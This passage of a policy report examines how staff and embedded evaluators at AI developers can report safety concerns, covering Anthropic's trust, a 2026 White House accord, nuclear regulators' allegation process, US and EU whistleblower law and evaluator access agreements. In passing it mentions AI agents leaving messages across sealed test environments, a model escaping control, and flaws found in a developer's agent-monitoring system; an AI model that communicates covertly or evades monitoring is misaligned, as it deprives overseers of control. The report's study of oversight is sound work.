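It is designed to have five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, was chair when Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The company has also announced the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and, in January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court whose background Anthropic (2026) describes as law and international affairs. These people could weigh a difficult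 allegation fairly, but they would need a specialist's help to interpret an agent's logs.

Anthropic describes the trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership on benefits and risks, which is quite different from investigating a complaint. The trust does not run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power in the prospectus to dismiss the chief executive. To stop the engineer's test, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which would take until the following week at best.

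The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but one of those four was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, and Anthropic's chief executive can break a tie. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

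The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the trustees may demand documents or what it would take to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's listing documents to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust still looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust comes close on appointment and pay, but Anthropic has a say in choosing trustees, and its insiders may be able to override them.

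Anthropic's board also has its own safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Someone reporting a concern at Anthropic might do best to write to this committee first and turn to the trustees if it fails to act. Because the committee is part of the board, its independence depends on the trust, which elected both members.

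### The board committee in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee.

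The committee's job is to oversee the internal and external auditors, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord covers an outside "auditor or evaluator", and OpenAI linked its own assessment programme to the accord in November, so an embedded evaluator there may be able to argue for reporting directly to directors. An individual employee is in a weaker position, because the published descriptions mention reports from teams and auditors but none from staff acting alone. A company could address this by adding reports from individual staff to the committee's remit.

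The accord itself set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. At that meeting, the committee is to review the company's compliance with the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

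A company could also ignore all of this without breaking the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and designates no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. And the committee is internal to the company, like any board committee.

### Proposals for an external committee

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have named an unaffiliated committee to receive reports from its staff or evaluators. The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic, and those the accord calls for, are made up of either directors or people who choose directors. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked for an independent expert organisation as one recipient but did not specify who would run it.

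In 2024 the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed a lighter option in MIT Technology Review, an AI safety hotline that staff could ring to discuss a worry with an expert before deciding whether to make a formal complaint. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has since set up a similar service, Third Opinion, which puts insiders' questions to outside experts without asking for confidential information. This would suit the staff who saw the message board in May 2026 and were unsure what it meant. An adviser could have told them that agents communicating across sealed test environments deserved a senior person's attention. But neither a hotline nor an advice service can make a developer act, so the caller still needs somewhere to send the report.

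Turning an advice service into an external committee would need funding that developers cannot withdraw. One developer, Meta (then Facebook), set up such funding for a different purpose in 2019, when it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about what users may post. The board was not wholly external, because Facebook helped choose the first members, but the company could not cut off the money after a ruling it disliked.

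Several developers could fund a committee in the same way and let others, such as universities and professional bodies, choose its members. Members could serve a single fixed term and be removed only for misconduct and only by their fellow members. A shared committee would see patterns across companies, and it could more easily afford permanent technical staff and secure rooms than six separate committees. Its founders would need legal advice, because Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination between developers to slow AI development. A committee that only receives reports seems less exposed to that charge than one that sets the pace of research.

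### How nuclear regulators handle workers' allegations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, has long combined on-site inspectors with an outside recipient for complaints. According to Charnock and colleagues, it stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. NRC regulations give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to the site's security and radiation rules. The operator must give them office space and may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming.

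A worker who sees something wrong can tell an NRC resident inspector in person or contact the agency elsewhere. The NRC calls the complaint an allegation, and the worker does not have to prove it. The inspector passes it to an allegation coordinator, and a review board of NRC managers and specialists meets to decide what to do about it, normally within 30 days, or sooner if the danger is immediate.

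The board can send inspectors, refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing to the agency's investigators, or ask the operator to examine the matter and reply in writing. Before asking the operator, it considers whether doing so would reveal who complained or put the managers under suspicion in charge of the inquiry. NRC staff assess the operator's answer before closing the case. If the agency knows who the worker is, it writes to them to acknowledge the allegation and later to explain what it found.

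Two features of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) inspection system would transfer well to AI. First, someone other than the inspector decides whether to pursue a complaint, which makes the job easier for an inspector who works in the same building as the plant's managers. An embedded evaluator would benefit from the same separation. Second, the NRC is required by law to recover most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, but those companies cannot choose their inspectors or refuse to pay because of a bad finding. Industry money threatens independence less when the companies paying it have no discretion over it.

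The NRC has also missed serious problems. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer, objected to how the Millstone plant in Connecticut moved spent fuel into its cooling pool, a practice the NRC turned out to have known about for years. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the plant's operator to hire an independent third party to oversee how the company handled employees' safety concerns. The operator paid for the overseers, but the NRC had to approve them and decided when the arrangement could end. This is probably the nearest nuclear equivalent of an external committee for an AI developer, and it was created because neither the company's own channel nor the resident inspectors had been enough.

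The biggest obstacle to copying the NRC's system is that it depends on licensing. The NRC can fine an operator or shut down a plant, and the operator can't ask the inspectors to leave. METR and Apollo Research have access only with the AI developer's consent. The NRC also checks complaints against detailed technical requirements that the operator didn't write, whereas an AI developer mostly writes its own safety framework.

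AI reports also differ from nuclear ones in how quickly they need review and how many people could have made them. A 30-day review suits a badly maintained valve at a nuclear plant better than an AI test that starts on Friday. Hundreds of people work at the plant, and many of them might have noticed the valve. If only four people know how an AI test environment connects to the internet, even a carefully worded question from the committee may identify the reporter.

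### Whether outside escalation would deter developers

Developers that fear an outside report can decline to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues raise this objection specifically to government escalation, because it exposes developers to legal, regulatory and reputational risk. METR's pilot at Anthropic apparently had no formal route for reporting to an outsider, but it found flaws that the company then fixed. Demanding such a route might have prevented the pilot.

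One reply is that refusing the channel does not remove the risk. Staff can already approach an attorney general or a journalist, as the cases at OpenAI showed. A tiered channel usually gives the developer the first chance to respond, and an external committee can dismiss a mistaken allegation in confidence. A developer's lawyers might reasonably prefer that to press coverage. This argument is weaker for evaluators, because they may be bound by strict confidentiality terms and would have had nothing to report if the developer had kept them out.

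The terms can also reduce the drawbacks of outside reporting. The developer and the evaluation organisation could limit outside escalation to imminent danger, suspected lawbreaking and false statements to authorities, leaving ordinary research findings with the safety officer. They could keep source code and model weights on the developer's premises and let the committee's specialist inspect them there. If all six signatories of the accord adopted the same terms, none would be disadvantaged by accepting them.

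A third consideration is the purpose of the access. If evaluators are there to help a willing company find bugs, outside escalation matters little, and it would be foolish to lose the access over it. Amodei, however, wants embedded evaluators to verify that developers keep their promises. An evaluator who can report a broken promise only to the company that broke it has not verified anything for the public. A developer that insists on such terms could still benefit from the visit, but it should not present it as independent verification.

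Nobody yet knows how strongly escalation clauses deter developers from granting access. No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn access because of one, but that may be because few evaluators have asked for such a clause. The objection will be much weaker where the law requires outside scrutiny. Illinois, for instance, will require large developers to commission an annual independent audit, although an audit gives outsiders much less access than evaluators embedded in the company have. Until the law requires such scrutiny, evaluation organisations whose services are sought by several developers are in the best position to ask for an outside recipient, and they would have more influence if they asked together.

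## Which laws protect the reporter

US whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report to a public authority or to someone inside their own company. A private outside committee is neither, so someone who reports only to it may have no statutory protection. Embedded evaluators have a further problem because most of these laws prohibit retaliation by a person's employer, and the developer does not employ them.

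### California's general whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report lawbreaking. The code defines an employee as "any person employed by an employer, private or public", according to CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act*. That definition excludes genuine independent contractors. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

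*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff by Kodama and Chen (2026) of METR, explains that a breach of SB 53 counts as a reportable violation. An office manager who learns that a large developer ignored its own safety framework can therefore report it, even though she has no safety duties.

Section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", which solves the problem of duty speech for the people it covers. It also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes they have gone, or may go, to the authorities. This could help an employee who had written only to an external committee, if the company dismissed her because it expected her to go to the attorney general next. She would need evidence that her managers expected this.

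An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for lost earnings. The employer faces a civil fine of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to Shouse Law Group. Ganz and Koch note that in California the fine goes to the person harmed. Under SB 497, a California law in force since 2024, an employer that punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report is presumed to have retaliated unless it rebuts that presumption.

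The section has two gaps that matter at an AI company. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it does not stop an employer from enforcing its rules on trade secrets or confidential communications with lawyers. A developer could argue that it dismissed someone for attaching a secret technical document to a report, not for reporting. An employee who describes the violation and says where the evidence is, without copying it, gives the company less basis for that argument.

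### What SB 53 adds

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has protected some reports of danger. It protects only a "covered employee", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls that definition ambiguous and adds that the law applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

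A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is clearly covered, but an engineer who maintained OpenAI's shared software store and noticed agents leaving messages in it might not be. A developer has to notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending one to each of them at least once a year. A company that sends individual notices has to decide who is covered, and staff would benefit from knowing whether they are covered before they need the protection.

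According to the text on FindLaw, SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports and risk summaries there. An employee who warned that office about a lawful but dangerous test would have no protection under SB 53. If the warning also showed a breach of law, section 1102.5 would cover it, because the office is a government agency. Sending the warning to the attorney general instead would avoid this gap in protection.

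Directors probably qualify as people with authority over an employee, particularly those on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, who can halt a release. The case for Anthropic's trustees is weaker because they choose directors but do not run the company. An external committee has no authority over staff, so a covered employee who wants to report to one and still have statutory protection should also send the same report to the attorney general.

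SB 53 gives reporters more protection from secrecy obligations than section 1102.5 does. A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports, and this ban has no exception for trade secrets.

### Burden of proof and remedies in California

Under SB 53, an employee who sues must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not have been the main reason. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Section 1102.5 claims follow the same two steps.

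Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI illustrates how these protections would apply. If his warnings about monitoring went to managers and he had reasonable cause to see a catastrophic risk, he would still have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him for the alleged mishandling of information alone. His conversations with METR would not themselves be protected reports, because an outside evaluator is not a listed recipient.

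A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as one keeping her in her job, before the case is decided. She needs to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage her colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the developer pay her lawyers' fees. These are strong remedies for an employee whose equity is about to vest, but the developer may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

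### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 also requires each large developer to run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and what it has done in response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

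The company needs a system that lets an anonymous reporter return for updates without giving her name, for example with a case number and password. SB 53 does not specify who must run the process or how quickly anyone must read a report. An engineer worried about a test on Friday could wait until next month for her first update. Ganz and Koch recommend putting the board in charge and keeping the process independent of both executives and the legal team. SB 53 requires neither, so a company could comply while sending every report to its general counsel.

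### Federal law on securities, contracts and trade secrets

Securities law can protect someone who reports that a developer misled its investors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 covers companies whose securities are publicly registered, such as Alphabet and Meta, and will cover Anthropic once its shares are registered. It protects employees who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The burden of proof works as it does under SB 53, and the remedies include reinstatement and back pay. An employee usually has only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

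The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 lets people go directly to court and offers them double back pay, but only if they reported to the SEC before the retaliation. It also covers private companies, because they can also defraud investors. Its text does not shift the burden of proof to the employer as Sarbanes–Oxley does.

The SEC may pay a reporter 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The anonymous complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements relied on rules of this kind. But the SEC now enforces Rule 21F-17 less often, and its awards to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

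Another law protects the staff of federal contractors and subcontractors, including developers that sell to the federal government. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but only if the danger relates to a federal contract or grant. In April 2026 the Senate passed a bill to close gaps in this protection and sent it to the House, according to Capitol Releases.

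The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, whether or not they are employees, from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection would defeat a trade-secret claim against an evaluator who gave the attorney general a log showing that the developer lied to the state.

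The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, or disclosures to a committee of scientists. A designer might have a lawyer receive reports of suspected lawbreaking on the committee's behalf, since the Act does not require the lawyer to be the reporter's own. It is doubtful that the immunity would survive if the lawyer passed the secret to the other members. The Act also does not stop the developer from ending the reporter's access or job.

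### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports resemble those in SB 53, but it does not appear to add any protection for reporters. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Ganz and Koch cite section 740's danger standard as a model because it does not depend on how the harm would happen.

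Section 740 covers current and former employees and individual contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. A safety researcher in New York can report a danger that would injure ten people, which is below SB 53's threshold of more than 50. Courts can order reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful violations, punitive damages.

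It is less clear whether Illinois's new law on frontier developers, SB 315, adds any protection for reporters, because the state's general whistleblower statute already covers reports of danger as well as lawbreaking. In both states, the existing law covers reports about the conduct of the reporter's own employer, so it is of limited use to an evaluator.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give developers' staff federal protection in every state. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, according to U.S. Congress. Twenty-two groups sent that committee's chair a letter supporting the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. According to Legal 500, Grassley tried in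 late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending in November.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to the attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague able to act. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, describes the bill as using the same two-step burden of proof as California. The remedies are reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes litigation costs. A reporter could complain within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of discovering the relevant facts if that is later, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of court. The bill offers no financial reward.

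Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could plausibly return.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic risk, is a poor substitute. It grew out of the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, which did include whistleblower protections for employees, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) and introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Representative Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, said in September that he hoped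 for a hearing in November and that the separate bills might reach a floor vote in December.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes no protections for reporters. It says the largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organisations and give them access to unredacted records at any time. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The summary mentions no protection for the organisation's staff if the developer responded by pressing for their removal.

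The bill would also override state rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the summary lists SB 53 as a target. SB 53's whistleblower section does not clearly belong to any of those categories, so it might remain in force. But it protects two kinds of report, and one of them is that the developer broke SB 53's safety rules. If federal law displaced those rules, the section would protect only reports of catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 would still protect California employees who report breaches of the federal replacement, because it also covers violations of federal law.

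The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make some of those breaches easier to identify. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 generally requires a death or injury. If a developer hid a model's escape that hurt nobody, it would break the federal law, and a California employee could report it as a violation of law.

### The European Union

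The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers, shareholders and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that, from August, it would protect employees who report breaches of the EU's AI Act if their contracts are under EU law.

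The Directive applies through each member state's own laws. A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and may go to an internal channel or a public authority. In court, the reporter has to show that they reported and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the person who caused it has to justify their actions. This is easier for reporters than the California test, which requires them to first show a link between the report and the harm.

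The report must concern a breach of the AI Act, but neglecting a serious danger may count as one, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Directive also protects public disclosure in limited cases, such as when the public interest is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

The Directive lets a company have an outside body run its internal reporting channel, so a developer in the EU could appoint a committee to do this, and reports to the committee would count as internal reports. It also protects organisations that have a work-related connection to the reporter, and it forbids cancelling a contract for services early as retaliation. A developer might therefore be breaking the law if it ended its agreement with an evaluation organisation because one of the organisation's evaluators had gone to a regulator.

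Most embedded assessments have taken place in California, and a METR employee there probably has no contract under EU law. The EU's *Code of Practice* for developers of general-purpose models may help a little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not signed the Code. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives a competent authority information about systemic risk acquired in work "performed for the Signatory". The promise covers legal action as well as dismissal. An evaluator whose organisation takes no fee may have to argue that the work was for the developer, and the Code gives evaluators no direct claim in court. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the Code in August 2026.

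In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports. For the first months, anonymity was more useful to reporters than any legal protection, because the Directive did not yet cover the AI Act. An evaluator in California with a California contract can still use the tool, but reporting to a European office does not give them European employment rights.

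### Whether an outside evaluator is protected

An evaluator employed by another organisation often has some protection against that organisation, but very little against the developer under US law.

| Law | Protected against the developer? | Protected against the evaluation organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | No, unless a court treats the developer as a second employer | Yes, for reports of lawbreaking to an authority or the evaluator's own superiors |
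| California SB 53 | Probably not, though the definition leaves room for argument | No, because it binds only developers |
| New York section 740 | Only if the developer engaged the evaluator directly | Probably not, because the report must concern the employer's conduct |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Doubtful | Possibly, for reports of fraud at a public company for which the organisation is a contractor |
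| Dodd–Frank Act and Rule 21F-17 | The developer may not block a report to the SEC, but only the SEC enforces this | Yes, for reports to the SEC |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | From trade-secret claims only | From trade-secret claims only |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | No | Unclear |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably, where an EU country's law applies | Yes, where an EU country's law applies |
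| EU *Code of Practice* | Signatories promise not to retaliate, but the evaluator cannot sue on the promise | No |

Section 1102.5 can protect a reporter even when the lawbreaker is not her employer. If a METR employee in California told the attorney general that a developer had filed a false statement, METR could not lawfully dismiss her for it. The developer could still refuse to let her back into the building. She might argue that the developer had become her second employer by controlling her working conditions, and employee-like access would strengthen that argument. But the developer does not pay her or set her hours, so she would probably lose.

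An embedded evaluator could argue that SB 53 protects them, because it defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing" certain risks without saying whose employee. Read literally, that definition fits an embedded evaluator well, and the ban on retaliation applies to the developer. But legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, and the rest of the section seems to assume that the developer is the employer. Until a court accepts the literal reading, it would be risky to rely on it.

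Gitau and colleagues cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) as a close parallel. The Supreme Court held that Sarbanes–Oxley protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The plaintiffs worked for firms that managed mutual funds and alleged retaliation by those firms. *Lawson* therefore supports protecting an evaluator against the evaluation organisation, but gives much less support for protecting one against a developer that shuts the evaluator out. The case also concerned shareholder fraud, so it would not help someone who reported a dangerous test that investors had no interest in.

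None of these US laws clearly prevents a developer from ending its work with the whole evaluation organisation. The evaluator would keep her job and salary, so there may be no employment dispute for a court to hear. Until the law changes, evaluators in the US have to rely on the access agreement for protection against the developer.

### The proposed amendments

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, want Congress to close this gap in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In a joint analysis by Gitau and colleagues, they propose protecting anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also replace "individual" with "person" so that an evaluation organisation could qualify. The ban on retaliation would extend to any entity whose written contract gives it influence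 over the reporter's work for the developer.

This would apply to a developer that withdrew access or asked METR to replace an evaluator it found troublesome. It would also cover more people than its purpose requires, since business customers often try unreleased models under written agreements. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch's guide for the same two groups, has narrower wording that would cover third parties that help to assess, manage or address critical risk, and their employees. That includes METR and Apollo Research without making every early customer a potential plaintiff.

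The other main amendments to the bill would:

- count equity as part of double back pay
- presume retaliation if the employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless it can prove otherwise
- treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and let the person stay and work for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending
- forbid contracts that discourage reports, even if the company never enforces them
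- let a reporter keep their position while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated
- protect people who help a reporter, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal
- fine organisations up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and individuals up to $10,000
- make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the reporter had disclosed a serious public danger

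The equity proposal has the clearest basis in how AI companies pay people. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts have disagreed about whether stock options count as wages. If a court excluded equity, double back pay could be little more than the person's ordinary total pay.

The rule against contracts that discourage reporting would have applied to OpenAI's old exit agreements. As drafted, the bill stops a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who has already reported, but the clause would still keep many people from reporting in the first place.

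AIWI and CARMA have not settled on a position on public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if earlier reports had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. Ganz and Koch, writing in the same month, recommend against protecting it because they consider such protection unprecedented in the US. That is an overstatement, because federal employees can already go to journalists with much of what the Whistleblower Protection Act covers, though private employees have no comparable general right.

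### Trade secrets, liability and cost

Developers have good reason to worry that new disclosure rights could expose their trade secrets, especially when those rights cover evaluators who may work at OpenAI one month and Anthropic the next. The added risk is modest for reports to public officials, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act already lets people disclose secrets to them in confidence when they suspect lawbreaking. Congress could extend the same protection to confidential reports of serious dangers.

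The proposal on public disclosure is harder to defend on this point because it excludes classified information but not trade secrets. A person who sincerely and reasonably feared an imminent danger could publish details that helped a competitor or helped an attacker exploit the flaw. Congress could leave that amendment out and still protect evaluators who report to a regulator.

The most serious objection to a 90-day presumption of retaliation is the liability it creates for developers, and this liability is greater with evaluators than with employees. An embedded evaluator may report problems every week, so almost any decision to end or shorten an assessment would come within 90 days of a report and be presumed retaliatory. While access remains voluntary, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to invite evaluators at all. The drafters could reduce this risk by starting the 90 days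 only when someone files a formal report, and by exempting assessments that end on their agreed date.

Criminal liability would also make managers cautious about disciplining someone, even when they have a sound reason. The proposed offence requires a knowing and wilful act with intent to retaliate, which should protect managers who make an honest mistake. Even so, a manager who risked five years in prison might leave a careless employee in charge of dangerous systems because that employee had once filed a report.

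The cost of compliance looks manageable for large developers. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, suggests that they train managers, review their confidentiality agreements and give investigators access to AI expertise. But a fine of 1 percent of annual revenue would be $50 million for a single violation by a company with $5 billion in revenue.

The ordinary burdens of the law would be heavier for evaluation organisations. If the amended law treated them as employers too, a small nonprofit that dismissed an evaluator for poor work could have to prove its reasons by clear and convincing evidence. Ganz and Koch also want employers to pay a successful reporter's legal fees but not to recover their own when a claim fails. Congress could cap damages against small nonprofits but not against the largest developers.

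Supporters answer the cost argument by pointing to how much whistleblowers find. Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries showing that whistleblowers uncovered 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. AI safety concerns may be harder to confirm than fraud, which usually leaves financial records. The figures also exclude the time companies spend on mistaken reports.

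## Writing the evaluator's agreement

US law does little to protect embedded evaluators against developers, so most of their protection has to come from the access agreement between the developer and the evaluation organisation. According to Princeton CITP, Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

A badly written agreement can also hurt an evaluator more than an employee. SB 53 bans contract terms that block certain reports, but the ban probably doesn't cover evaluators. A confidentiality clause that a developer could not fully enforce against its own safety staff may therefore bind an evaluator completely.

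Both sides should settle the terms before the evaluator arrives, because the developer has little reason to grant a right to report something embarrassing once the evaluator knows about it. Charnock and colleagues note that cybersecurity testers already agree on rules of engagement with a company before they start, and they suggest contract templates so that nobody has to draft each agreement from scratch.

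### The agreements of 2026

METR ran a one-off three-week pilot at Anthropic in March, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. METR gave Anthropic its full findings privately and later included some of them in a wider report on four developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR could publish that report without the developers' approval, although it acknowledged that the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

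OpenAI set tighter terms for the pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only the broad summary. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. They had not intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC story.

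In November, OpenAI agreed to different terms with each of its four assessors. The table draws on press reports and on OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements, as thezvi quotes them.

| Arrangement | Task and length | Publication | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Part of the system that monitors internal agents; one person for three weeks | METR did not need Anthropic's approval | No formal escalation process described |
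| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Monitoring of internal agents; two people for three weeks | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose | Escorts; OpenAI's devices stayed on site |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Approved staff only; attestation of what staff said |
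| METR at OpenAI, November | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Approved models, documents and researchers |
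| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings as the work progresses | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |

An OpenAI employee with a concern would need to know which of these teams are allowed to hear it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx probably meant Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI says their access includes researchers who can provide context, whereas it describes METR's access as covering saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data.

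### Exceptions to confidentiality

The usual weak clause lets an evaluator disclose confidential information only with the developer's consent or when the law requires it. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The exception for legal requirements covers little beyond court orders. The law does not usually require an evaluator to warn the attorney general, so a voluntary warning could breach the contract even if it was accurate and urgent.

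Charnock and colleagues suggest that the agreement preserve "any applicable whistleblowing rights". That wording helps people who already have such rights, but it may not help an evaluator whom no statute protects against the developer. The agreement therefore has to create those rights itself.

A strong clause lets the evaluator give confidential information to listed recipients without asking or telling the developer. The list should include the external committee, public authorities and the evaluator's own lawyer. The clause should also override anything else the evaluator signs, because a visitor's form or a laptop policy could otherwise prohibit these disclosures. The developer then cannot treat a report to a listed recipient as a breach just because it contains confidential material.

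Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to set practical limits on what evaluators can report, and that these protections could expose developers to more liability. The clause can reduce both problems by letting the evaluator share only what the recipient needs to understand the concern and by keeping source code and model weights on the developer's premises.

### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work done within agreed limits. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends that organisations make this promise to people who look for flaws in their systems under a published policy. In March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for similar protection for outsiders who test AI models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that these testers risked bans or even lawsuits under companies'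 terms of service.

Embedded evaluators have permission to test, so they are more likely to get into trouble for going outside the agreed scope than for the testing itself. An evaluator tracing a missing record might open another project's folder. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers log evaluators' activity, partly to catch this.

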